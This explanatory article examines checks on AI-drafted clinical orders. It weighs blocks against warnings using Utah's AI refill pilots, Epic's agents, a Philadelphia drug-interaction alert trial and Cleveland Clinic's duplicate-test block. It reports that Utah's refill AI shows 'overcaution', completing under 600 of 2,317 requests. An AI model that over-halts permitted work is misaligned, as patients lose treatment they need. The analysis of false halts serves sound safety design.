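# Checking AI-proposed clinical orders against the patient's record before they take effect: halting versus warning

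## How an AI-proposed order takes effect, and where a check can stop it

A clinical order is an instruction to give a patient a drug, run a test, carry out a procedure or arrange a visit to another clinician. In the United States, clinicians mostly write orders in the electronic health record, the software that also holds the patient's notes, test results and medication list. The order entry part of that software takes the orders, and the clinical decision support part checks them, for instance by warning of an allergy or a double dose. For decades people composed the orders, but AI systems now do so too. This raises two questions that decision support used to leave mostly to the clinician: whether anything in the patient's record gives a reason for the order, and what should happen if nothing does.

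An AI-proposed order is an order that an AI system has drafted but that has not yet taken effect. A pre-commit check automatically compares the draft with the patient's record and with the rules before anyone acts on it. The check can be rule-based, using fixed program logic that gives the same answer for the same input, or model-based, using a language model that reads the order and the record and gives a verdict.

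### From the visit to the pharmacy

*Delivering Real-time Clinical Orders using AI* (2025) describes the first steps in detail. It was written by engineers at Carbon Health, a US chain of clinics with its own record software. During the visit, the software transcribes the conversation, and a small language model scans the transcript for moments when the clinician says they intend to order something. When it finds one, another model, trained on the company's past visits, drafts the order. A program then looks up the drug in the clinic's catalogue, confirms that it exists and that the dose is within limits, and fills in the package details. The draft appears on the clinician's screen with buttons to add, edit or skip it. All this takes less than eight seconds and happens three to five times per appointment. By September 2025, more than 500 clinicians had used the system in over 100,000 appointments.

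The catalogue lookup would catch an invented drug or a wildly wrong dose. But it would pass a correctly dosed antibiotic for a patient with no infection, because neither the catalogue nor the dose limits contain anything about the patient's illness.

Suppose a patient comes in about blood pressure and mentions that amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, cleared up a sinus infection last winter. The clinician replies that amoxicillin would be worth trying again if the infection came back. The AI mistakes this reply for a decision and drafts an order for a week of amoxicillin along with the visit note. The dose is correct and the patient has no allergy, but the note covers only blood pressure and a change of tablets and lists no infection.

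The order now waits as a draft beside a repeat prescription and a blood test. At the end of the visit the clinician signs all three together. The clinic's system sends the prescriptions to a pharmacy, where a pharmacist fills them, and the test request to a laboratory, where a technician draws the sample. In a hospital a nurse might give the first dose within the hour. The commit is the moment when an order stops being a draft and others begin to act on it. Dropping the amoxicillin takes one click before the commit, but afterwards somebody has to notice the mistake, ring the pharmacy and find out whether the patient has started the course.

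### Supported, contradicted or silent

A check on the amoxicillin order has to look for an indication, the condition or finding that justifies an order for this patient. It can look in the encounter record, which is everything staff have documented about the current visit or stay: notes, vital signs, results, orders and medications given. It can also look in the problem list, a coded list of the patient's conditions that carries over from visit to visit and that clinicians maintain with varying care.

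If the note describes twelve days of facial pain and a diagnosis of bacterial sinusitis, the record supports the order. If it describes a viral cold and a plan to wait without antibiotics, the record contradicts the order. The record in the example contains nothing about an infection, so it is silent on the order.

When the chart contains no reason for an order, the result is hard to interpret, because there may be no reason or the clinician may not have written it down yet. For example, the clinician may have seen an infected cut on the patient's hand and decided to treat it, but not yet documented it. Rereading the note won't reveal the cut, but the clinician can settle the matter in seconds if prompted.

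Supporting evidence in the record can also mislead when the same AI writes both the note and the order. If the software had misheard the remark about last winter and also put "sinusitis" in the draft note, a check would have found an indication for the amoxicillin. Temperature readings, laboratory results and older entries on the problem list are safer evidence in this respect, because the AI did not produce them from the same conversation. A note that the clinician has read and corrected is also safer.

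How the software acts on the result is a separate choice. A soft stop is a warning that the person ordering can dismiss alone. A hard stop is a block that they cannot dismiss alone, and a near-hard stop is a block that lifts after a call or request to someone else. Going ahead despite a warning or block is an override. A halt holds the order in draft until someone finds support for it or changes it, or someone with the authority to release it does so. For the amoxicillin, a halt could be as mild as a box where the clinician enters what the drug is for. A clinician who meant to treat the cut types "infected laceration, left hand", the order goes out, and the note is more complete.

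A false halt is a halt on an order that was justified. One may delay a clinician by only a few seconds, but forty a day, or one at night on a drug the patient needs at once, are much more serious. Block precision is the share of blocked actions that deserved to be blocked. Soft stops can cause alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings unread after seeing many that did not matter.

### Where a check can run

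The earliest useful point for a check is when the drug is selected. A message at that point reaches the clinician while the decision is still open and easy to change. But the note is often only half written by then, so the absence of information from it means very little. Carbon Health's software looks for new orders about once a minute during the appointment, and its first suggestion may well come before the clinician has examined the patient.

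At signing, the order has its final dose and duration, the note is as complete as it will be before the order takes effect, and the person who knows the reason for the order is still at the screen. Insurers' coverage checks can also run then. The drawback of checking at this point is that the clinician regards the work as finished and wants to move on.

Some orders may never pass through a signing screen. An agent is an AI program that pursues a goal through a loop of steps, calling on other software as it goes. It places an order by sending the health record system a request to write one, which the system can inspect and refuse. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a post for the trade association of record vendors, argue that organizations must govern which systems an agent can write to and attach preconditions and escalation triggers to each action. They add that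 an agent's steps go by faster than anyone can watch, so people have to supervise it through the log. The log helps people reconstruct an error later, but a precondition is checked while the order is still a draft. For example, the system could require the encounter record to list an infection before an agent may order an antibiotic.

A check just before the commit can catch problems that an earlier check would miss. Facts can change between the earlier check and the signature, for example when a throat swab comes back negative, a colleague orders the same drug, or the clinician edits the dose. Every order also has to be committed, whether a person typed it, accepted a suggestion or let an agent write it. A check that runs only at drug selection would miss orders from an agent that never opens the selection screen.

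### What AI could order by late 2026

At Carbon Health, a clinician still accepts each draft. Epic, a leading US vendor of health records, has been moving toward software that does more of the work itself. In March, MedCity News (2026) described Epic's agents: Art helps clinicians with documentation and coding, Emmie helps patients with scheduling and lab results, and Penny handles billing tasks. Health systems can also build their own agents inside Epic with an "agent factory". Hughes (2026) reports in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* that in August Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first to go live with an Epic tool for office visits that uses AI to draw insights from patient records.

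Diaz (2026) reported in October that Epic was looking at agents for routine visits as a way to reduce appointment delays (*Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). The same month, Epic gave its agents, and those its customers build, the ability to perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). It plans both incoming and outgoing agent connections for 2027, and developers and policy veterans are asking which tasks outside software will be able to perform and who controls access (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). If outside agents become able to write orders, a hospital cannot count on each of them to check its own work, so the check would have to sit at the record, where the write requests arrive.

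### Utah's pilots

Utah has already let AI act on prescriptions outside the hospital. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a field can together temporarily waive particular state rules for one company. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three companies, Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI, whose software may refill prescriptions that a licensed clinician has written. A fourth, Nolla Health, may diagnose low-acuity acne and start treatment. A fifth, Expect Fitness, covers assessments and physical therapy exercises but does not prescribe.

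The refill lists cover roughly 20 to 200 drugs, and none includes a controlled substance. Doctronic's list is an appendix to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025. It has 192 entries, each with one or two diagnoses, such as allopurinol with gout and hyperuricemia, or amlodipine with hypertension and cardiovascular disease. The office has since removed butalbital and flecainide. Amoxicillin is not on the list. Nolla's AI may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Clindamycin is an antibiotic, but the pilot treats only acne, so every prescription has the same indication.

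A Doctronic renewal begins with an identity check and a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name, then queries Surescripts, a network with pharmacy dispensing data, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a Utah-licensed physician. Otherwise the AI interviews the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. One of its eight steps, "Indication Review", determines and verifies the condition the drug was prescribed for. The AI then applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal toward the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It must pass the case on when it falls outside the guidelines, when information conflicts, when the clinical picture is too complex, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also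 ask for a physician.

Nolla has blunter exclusions, blocking or escalating any patient who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has a severe or nodular case, a contraindication, or organ impairment. The office wants any future proposal for new prescriptions to have similar deterministic, rules-based guardrails. It also tells companies to treat an escalation as the tool working correctly, and writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

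Physicians review much of the AI's work at first and less later. Doctronic originally needed 250 patients to leave the first stage. The office now requires 250 prescriptions in each medication group and must approve the move to the next stage. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* gives the figures for Legion, whose AI refills psychiatric drugs.

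| Pilot | Before the prescription goes out | Next stage, after it has gone out | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | A physician reviews every renewal | Physicians review the next 1,000 | Monthly review of 5–10% |
| Legion Health | A clinician reviews the first 250 requests; agreement must exceed 98% | Clinicians review the next 1,000; threshold of 99% | Sampling, and audits after incidents |
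| Nolla Health | Two physicians approve every prescription | Weekly review, once agreement reaches 95% with no missed hard stop | Monthly audit of at least 10% |

Doctronic's check reads different information from the one in the amoxicillin example. The AI learns the indication from the patient, and the dispensing data show what a pharmacy filled but not why. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require the full health record. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a record would add: laboratory trends, new kidney disease or a pregnancy that the patient might not mention, and a recent note in which a doctor stopped the drug. Under the strict option, Doctronic could not renew a prescription until it had retrieved the patient's record or the patient had agreed to a free telehealth visit. The office preferred a softer rule, under which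 Doctronic must recommend one or the other and, if the patient declines, write down why.

The office defended the soft rule partly on grounds of access. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and many of them would have no record to retrieve. Pharmacists in most states already give emergency refills on dispensing history alone. The office also argued that the drug list leaves out the medicines for which a record matters most. This argument is weaker, because the office concedes in the same memorandum that a record is most useful to a prescriber in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. The office also asks for current laboratory values on file before the release of three drugs on the list, apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots and can cause bleeding. For these drugs, missing values halt the order.

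In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members and recommended suspending it immediately. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused, saying that at that stage a licensed physician still reviewed every refill before it reached a pharmacy.

Early results suggest the software is cautious. State of Utah slides for the board describe the system as "generally showing overcaution" and report that physicians agreed with it as often as with each other. According to company data in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January through September 2026. Not all the rest were false halts, because some escalations will have been right, and a request can also fail because the drug is off the list,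 the label is unreadable or the patient gives up.

### Who is there to read a warning

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, sorts clinical AI systems into five levels of autonomy. At A0, informational support, the software might display a guideline on sinusitis. At A1, advisory decision support, it suggests amoxicillin and leaves the ordering to the clinician. At A2, human-confirmed execution, it prepares the amoxicillin order, which then needs only authorization. At A3, bounded delegated action, it sends the order itself, within set limits. At A4, adaptive autonomous management, it might start, adjust and stop treatment over weeks.

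Each level applies to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. The most important boundaries are those between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the software begins to prepare executable actions, and the authors want explicit, informed authorization for each case before release. At A3, the software acts without that authorization. The authors propose controls that withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions supporting it fail, but say A1 or A2 may remain the right level. They offer the scheme as a way to classify systems, not as evidence that delegated action is safe.

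On this scale, a Doctronic renewal in the first stage is at A2 because a physician approves it before it goes out. In the next stage, the software and its checks are the same, but the renewal is at A3 because the physician reviews every case after it goes out.

A soft stop can work only if someone sees the warning before the order commits. At A2, the warning about the amoxicillin appears to someone who can act on it, though busy clinicians dismiss many warnings. At A3, nobody is at the screen, so if the software can proceed past the warning, the order commits anyway and the warning is only logged. By the time a physician reads the log in the weekly review, the patient has been taking the antibiotic for several days. To have any effect before the order commits, the check has to hold the order or send it to a person who can. A pharmacist may still catch the error afterward, and Doctronic has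 to mark its renewals as coming from an AI, but pharmacists usually see the prescription and the dispensing history, and seldom see the note, which records no infection.

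## The Philadelphia trial of a near-hard stop on a dangerous drug combination

Hospitals were blocking orders from human prescribers long before AI began to draft them. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) describes a randomized trial of such a block at two Philadelphia hospitals, the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania and Penn Presbyterian Medical Center, from August 2006 to February 2007. The block changed what clinicians ordered far more than the hospitals' usual practice did, but it also delayed treatment that four patients needed, so the trial ended early.

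The trial concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and is sold as Bactrim and Septra. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors give it to people with a clot in a deep vein, an irregular heartbeat or an artificial heart valve. Patients who take both drugs are roughly two to five times as likely to bleed. Brian Strom, the epidemiologist who led the trial, thinks most interaction warnings concern combinations that hardly matter, but in a release from Penn Medicine, the university's health system, he counted this pair among the very few that matter.

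The hospitals already had pharmacists phone any clinician who ordered the two drugs together and point out the risk. Even so, 166 inpatients received both in the 2003–04 fiscal year, according to CCEB's *Optimizing Use of Drugs*, a set of slides from Strom's research center.

### What the screen did

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to the new alert or to the usual phone calls, and included 1,971 of them in the final analysis. The alert fired when a clinician ordered warfarin or the antibiotic for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once. The clinician then saw a message that the system could not process the order.

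The alert's wording appears in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011). The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic had to stop the antibiotic first, and one ordering the antibiotic for an urgent need had to phone the inpatient pharmacy. The alert gave no instructions for adding warfarin while continuing the antibiotic.

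Clinicians could also get past the alert without a phone call by entering, as the reason for the antibiotic, prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. This was a small indication check that accepted one indication, which the clinician supplied. Clinicians used it for only seven alerts. Some may not have known about it, because the wording that Strom and Schinnar quote mentions only the phone call, although the slides describe a window that listed the exceptions.

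The alert also required the clinician to call the pharmacist about a stopped order, whereas under the usual practice the order went through and the pharmacist called the clinician.

### What counted as a desired response

During the trial the clinicians ordered one drug or the other 8,826 times. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 437 alerts fired, which the researchers reduced to 342 separate events. Of these, 194 were in the alert group and 148 were in the control group, where the order would have triggered an alert but no window appeared.

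A response counted as desired if, within ten minutes, the clinician had not reordered the drug that triggered the alert. In the alert group, 57.2% of responses were desired (111 of 194), against 13.5% in the control group (20 of 148). After adjustment for clinician type and for some clinicians triggering several alerts, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the alert, and the smallest reduction within the 95% confidence interval was about two thirds.

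Strom and Schinnar explain that ten minutes seemed a reasonable time for a clinician to react. But the measure does not capture whether the patient got the right drugs. Suppose a patient needs the antibiotic, but the alert blocks it and the doctor is called away before phoning the pharmacy. This counts as a desired response because the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Reordering the drug after half an hour also counts as a desired response, even if the patient ends up on both drugs.

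The measure could also err in the other direction. If a clinician followed the instructions by stopping the antibiotic and reordering warfarin, the definition, read literally, would count this as a failure, although the patient was no longer on both drugs. This may have happened fairly often, since warfarin accounted for 78 of the 83 reorders in the alert group.

The ten-minute limit probably also made the alert look more effective than it was. The window appeared at once, while a pharmacist might have needed longer than ten minutes to notice the order and reach the prescriber. If the prescriber then agreed to change the antibiotic, the change was not counted for the control group. The difference in how many patients took both drugs may therefore have been smaller than the gap between 57.2% and 13.5%.

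The numbers also come from fewer people than the size of the trial implies. The 194 alerts involved only 55 clinicians and 52 patients, or nearly four alerts per patient. Some of the repeats may have occurred because hospital doctors often order warfarin one day at a time, since the dose depends on the latest blood test.

The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the two groups still differed when the trial stopped. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the alert may have begun to wear off. Clinicians could not dismiss it with a click, so perhaps they had learned the quickest way to get around it.

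### The four delays

The university's ethics board nearly prevented the trial because its members were so sure the alert would work that they thought it might be unethical to leave half the clinicians without it, even though those clinicians would be following the hospitals' normal practice. This was the opposite of the reason the trial ended. The board agreed on condition that somebody monitored the trial for harm.

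Each month the investigators looked for patients who had needed the antibiotic and got it late, and for patients whose warfarin had been stopped by accident. MedPath's *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists both as secondary outcomes. The investigators found four cases where the alert was the likely or definite cause.

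Two patients did not get the antibiotic when they needed it. One received it three days late, although the hospital's infectious disease specialists had recommended it, a detail that a physician blogging as doctorrw (2010) found especially troubling in *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams*. The second patient was critically ill and needed the antibiotic to prevent an infection, but nobody prescribed it. The remaining two patients received their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

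The combination is dangerous, but doctors sometimes have good reason to use it. doctorrw notes that they can prescribe the two drugs together if they test the patient's clotting often, which is easy in a hospital. They can also lower the warfarin dose. IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* summarizes an editorial on the trial by David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Bates was most concerned about the antibiotic because it is the best single drug for certain serious infections. He judged that going without it was a greater risk for these patients than the interaction.

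The investigators reviewed the four patients' records and found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Penn Medicine's release also says that none of the four came to harm. But Strom told the *Wall Street Journal* that the alert "actually hurt people", as Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* reports. The record review is better evidence of what happened to the patients than his remark. The ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial about a month early. The hospitals abandoned the alert and went back to phone calls from pharmacists, and some 300 patients a year still received both drugs.

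According to IBTimes, Strom said clinicians probably got distracted partway through and never called the pharmacist. He thought a simpler procedure might reduce the risk. He also advised using hard stops very sparingly, for example when a doctor prescribes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

If Strom is right, the trouble came after the block, when the order depended on one busy person remembering to make a call. An AI-proposed order could be forgotten in the same way. The risk would be greater if an agent drafted the order on its own, because the clinician might not know the order existed. One remedy would be to send each halted order to a pharmacist, who would phone the clinician. That would combine the new block with the hospitals' old phone call, but the trial compared the two only as alternatives.

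### How often a block might delay treatment

Four cases show that a near-hard stop can keep urgent treatment from patients in ordinary hospital use, but they are too few to show how often it happens. Four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the alert is a rate of about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 19%. A hospital might accept the delays if the true rate were 2%, but probably not if it were 19%.

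The rate also depends on the denominator. The same four cases are about 2% of the 194 alerts, and roughly one in a thousand of the 4,203 prescriptions the alert group wrote for either drug. The last figure makes the alert look very safe mainly because nearly all of those prescriptions never triggered the block. The rate per blocked patient is more useful to anyone designing a check, because it can be compared with the harm that the block prevents in the same patients.

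The rate may be too high because the trial stopped after harms appeared, and such trials tend to stop when harms happen to have been unusually frequent. However, the investigators looked only for delays that were likely or definitely due to the alert, so they may have left out some doubtful ones, which would make the rate too low.

A statistical comparison with the control group also cannot show whether the alert caused the delays. Even if none of the 44 control patients had a similar delay, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight. The evidence that the alert caused the delays comes from the investigators' reading of each case.

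The researchers also did not count how many bleeds the alert prevented, so the decision to stop the trial weighed four known delays against a benefit of unknown size. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm, and say that somebody would need to review the records of the patients who received both drugs.

### A warning that asked for a reason

At the same two hospitals, the group also tested a milder alert, this time for warfarin with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), painkillers such as ibuprofen that also make bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings between August 2006 and December 2007. The control group saw the commercial software's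 standard message, which required no response. The other group had to respond before continuing. A copy of the trial's registration on Veeva describes an alert that made the prescriber pause and enter a specific "reason for override". Having to give a reason was meant to make prescribers reconsider.

It made no detectable difference. The table compares the two trials. An odds ratio below 1 means clinicians with the new alert were less likely to go ahead with the order.

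| | Antibiotic with warfarin | NSAID with warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| New alert | Block that lifted after a phone call or for one accepted reason | Warning that required a response |
| Control group | Phone call from a pharmacist | Passive message on screen |
| Desired responses with the new alert | 111 of 194 (57.2%) | 114 of 464 (25%) |
| Desired responses in the control group | 20 of 148 (13.5%) | 154 of 560 (28%) |
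| Adjusted odds ratio for going ahead (95% confidence interval) | 0.12 (0.045–0.33) | 1.22 (0.69–2.16) |

The interval for the NSAID alert includes both a modest benefit and a doubling of the odds of going ahead, but it rules out an effect nearly as large as the block's. The comparison is loose because the trials tested different drugs, painkillers in one and an antibiotic in the other, and used different control groups. Still, the results suggest that clinicians responded to being unable to proceed, and that having to explain themselves did little. Asking what an AI-proposed order is for might work no better if any answer releases the order. It might do more if the software compared the answer with the patient's record, but neither trial tested this.

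### Later reviews

The antibiotic trial compared a block with a phone call, so it cannot show how a hard stop performs against a soft one. Powers and colleagues at Yale University systematically reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, looking for studies that compared hard and soft stops. They defined a hard stop as a block that the user either cannot get past or needs a third party to lift, which includes near-hard stops.

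TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes the review's findings in detail. Four studies compared the two kinds of alert directly, and in three of them the hard stop worked better. In one of those three, on duplicate laboratory tests, the hard stop also saved more money. In the fourth study, on reminders to renew orders for physical restraints, both kinds worked better than no alert, and the researchers found no difference between them. None of the four compared how often patients came to harm, which was the outcome that ended the Philadelphia trial.

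Of the ten studies that reported on users' experience, three found that clinicians accepted the hard stops poorly and looked for ways around them. Such workarounds matter for any check that relies on the patient's record. In one hospital, a note template would not let doctors continue until they had recorded the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. Doctors avoided the template, and the purpose appeared in the records no more often than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the level that triggered the block. In a third, doctors completed a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this left inaccurate or contradictory entries in the chart.

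If clinicians respond in this way to a check for indications, they may add a false diagnosis just to release an order. The order would then appear to have support, and the false diagnosis could justify later orders too. The Yale team found that users accepted an alert more readily where designers had involved them, revised the alert several times and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed the block's good reception to how rarely it appeared.

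A more recent review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), covers 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds, most of them from a search that ran to September 2023. The alerts improved prescribing in 58 of the studies. Results were less favorable in randomized trials, where 8 of the 12 that tested interruptive alerts found a benefit and 4 found no effect. Most of the studies also fell short on quality, and only 2 of the 13 randomized trials concealed which group the next participant would join.

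The review is of limited help in choosing between halting and warning because it classes any alert that requires a response from the clinician as interruptive, whether it blocks the order or can be dismissed with one click. Bell and colleagues count the Philadelphia antibiotic trial among those that improved prescribing, and record its delays separately as unintended consequences without a detrimental outcome. The total of 58 includes this trial but does not show that an ethics board stopped it.

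A pilot trial from 2022–23 gives some idea of how often missing information can trigger an alert by mistake. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* covers apixaban and rivaroxaban, two newer drugs that prevent clots. Its alerts appeared when an order departed from the drug's label, and focused on the indication, the dose for the patient's kidney function and interactions with other drugs. Incomplete data caused 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%). Such a warning takes a moment of the prescriber's attention, but if the software had blocked the orders instead, about one block in 15 would have delayed a clot-preventing drug because of missing data.

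## Duplicate laboratory tests at Cleveland Clinic, and how warnings come to be ignored

Cleveland Clinic, a hospital system based in Ohio, has blocked some laboratory orders since January 2011. The Clinic calls the block a hard stop, but it is a near-hard stop like the one in Philadelphia. It applies to repeat orders for a test that someone has already ordered for the patient that day, which patients seldom need. The software only has to find the earlier order, not the doctor's reason for the test, so a missing diagnosis or a half-written note can't affect the check.

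The Clinic's regional hospitals instead use a soft stop for duplicate tests. The laboratory has published figures on both tools for more than a decade.

### How the Clinic chose the tests

Gary Procop, the pathologist who helped lead the project, blamed the duplicates on the ordering system. He says in *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (Today's Hospitalist, 2014) that a doctor could look up earlier orders in three clicks, which was "three clicks too many" on a busy ward. The extra blood draws annoyed patients, and enough draws can cause anemia.

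The Clinic first tried a pop-up that doctors could dismiss. *Strategies for Appropriate Test Utilization* (Procop, 2014) reports that specialists who cared for a narrow group of patients tended to heed it. But when the Clinic showed the same kind of pop-up to everyone who ordered a common test, for the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, most dismissed it.

A committee then listed a dozen tests that it thought nobody needed twice in a day, and posted the list on the Clinic's home page for the whole medical staff to review. The staff agreed to block repeats but insisted on an exception in case the doctor in charge of a patient still wanted one. That doctor could call the laboratory's client services desk, which recorded the doctor's name, department and reason and then arranged the test.

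No one complained, and the list grew to nearly 1,300 tests. The committee left out any test that doctors disagreed about. A technology specialist on the project could quickly take a test off the list, though doctors asked for this only a few times.

The block also displays the latest result of the test. Suppose a doctor orders a thyroid test without noticing that a colleague ordered one that morning. The window stops the order and shows the result, so the doctor has what they wanted and no reason to call. Procop considered showing the result even more important than the block itself, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. In Philadelphia, by contrast, the window withheld a drug, and the clinician had to make a phone call. A halt on an AI-proposed order could likewise show the result or the passage in the note that conflicts with the order.

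### What the two tools achieved

Procop, Keating and colleagues (2015) compared the tools directly in *Reducing duplicate testing*. The block stopped 92.3% of the duplicate orders that triggered it, and the soft stop 42.6%. The block saved $16.08 each time it fired, and the soft stop $3.52. Later figures come from Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship* web page and *Laboratory Stewardship Committee 2024 Annual Report*. The table gives the share of alerts after which the duplicate order did not go ahead.

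| Figures | Block, main campus | Soft stop, regional hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| To December 2013 | 93% | 40.1% (5,625 of 14,020) |
| 2015 comparison | 92.3% | 42.6% |
| 2022 | 99.2% (16,719 of 16,859) | About 15% |
| 2024 | 99.3% (14,845 of 14,952) | About 15% |

Differences between the hospitals can't explain all of the gap, and doctors at the main campus had already clicked through a pop-up. But the gap's exact size is unreliable, because the Clinic never tried both tools on the same doctors and the same tests. About half the practitioners at the regional hospitals were in private practice in 2014, and many might still write an order by hand and give it to a clerk to enter. A clerk who sees a warning can't judge whether the patient needs the test. The Clinic chose soft stops there partly so that clerks wouldn't be blocked from entering an order a doctor had given them, and it had not set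 up the phone route there.

The choice of tests also affects the success rates. The block began with tests that nobody disputed, which makes a high rate easier to achieve. In 2021 the Clinic added two very common blood tests, and the number of blocked orders rose from 3,324 to 24,345 in a year, so the recent percentages describe a different mix of orders from the 2015 comparison. The Clinic's goals for 2025 included extending the block to all its hospitals, which would allow a better comparison, before and after the change at the same sites.

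The 99% figure is also a poor measure of false halts. The Clinic counts a blocked order as unnecessary unless someone obtained a release, but some doctors will have had a good reason for the repeat and decided it wasn't worth a call. Procop expected that with a few extra steps "many will live without the duplicate". In 2024, doctors obtained releases for 107 orders. If all of those were justified, block precision was at most 99.3%, and the true figure could be well below that. Procop reports that a review of the first year's patient safety data found no problems with the block, which is reassuring, but such a review could easily miss a test that was delayed by a day.

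The Clinic's savings figure also leaves out the time doctors spent on the phone. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, a study of a visual aid meant to prevent duplicates without interrupting anyone, criticizes the figure for counting only materials and laboratory labor. With 107 releases in a year, doctors now spend little time on these calls, but they would spend much more if a check often halted orders they needed.

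For tests where the reason for ordering matters, the Clinic relies on people to review the orders. Genetic counselors in the laboratory read the indication on each genetic test order before the test runs, and in 2024 their reviews led to 370 orders being changed or canceled. A team of specialists also began reviewing orders for a test of drug resistance in cytomegalovirus, a virus that endangers transplant patients. They canceled 17 of 39 orders, for reasons such as the patient having too little virus in the blood or not having been treated for long enough. A pre-commit check on indications would have to do the same work as these reviewers, who canceled a far larger share of the virus tests than any duplicate rule would have caught.

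### Warnings by the million

The regional soft stop has become less effective as it has fired more often. It fired 14,020 times in its first eleven months. If the 20,086 tests it prevented in 2024 were 15% of its alerts, it fired about 134,000 times that year, and clinicians dismissed about 114,000 of those warnings. It prevented more duplicates than the same-day block did, but the Clinic reports that the share of dismissals is rising.

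Dismissal on this scale is normal. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, put the usual override range at 49–96% of alerts. The range comes from a review published in 2006, so it describes systems at least two decades old.

Some newer figures are higher. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports 101,492 allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.7 million interruptive alerts to staff of all kinds at Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023. Eleven of about 1,500 alert types produced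 nearly half of the overrides.

Each alert takes little time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a 2019 count of 53,106 inpatient alerts a month at a large academic health system, which took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is around five seconds per alert, spread over the whole staff. But this total doesn't include the effect on the work that alerts interrupt. One doctor in Australia described holding six pieces of information in mind when an alert appears and losing two of them.

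Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, including 15 clinicians who received alerts (nine residents, five advanced practice clinicians and one attending physician). The clinicians accepted false alarms about serious dangers, and some were content with a block where the safety risk was high, but they resented warnings that ignored facts already in the chart. One wanted the sepsis alert not to fire for a patient whose low blood pressure the team had already documented as normal for that person.

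The staff who managed the alerts had different priorities. Governance members said that safety leaders feared a missed warning more than a useless one, and an information systems employee called 20% acceptance "really good". Only four clinicians responded to an email sent to about 444, so the sample is small and probably skewed toward people with strong feelings about alerts. Still, the interviews help explain why alerts accumulate at the hospital, which has thousands of them and retires at most two a month.

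### Habit and good judgment

A clinician may override a warning out of habit, without taking it in, or after correctly deciding that it doesn't apply to this patient. An override rate doesn't distinguish between the two. The hospital should fix or remove a poor warning, but if clinicians ignore a good one out of habit, the hospital may need to show it less often or replace it with a block.

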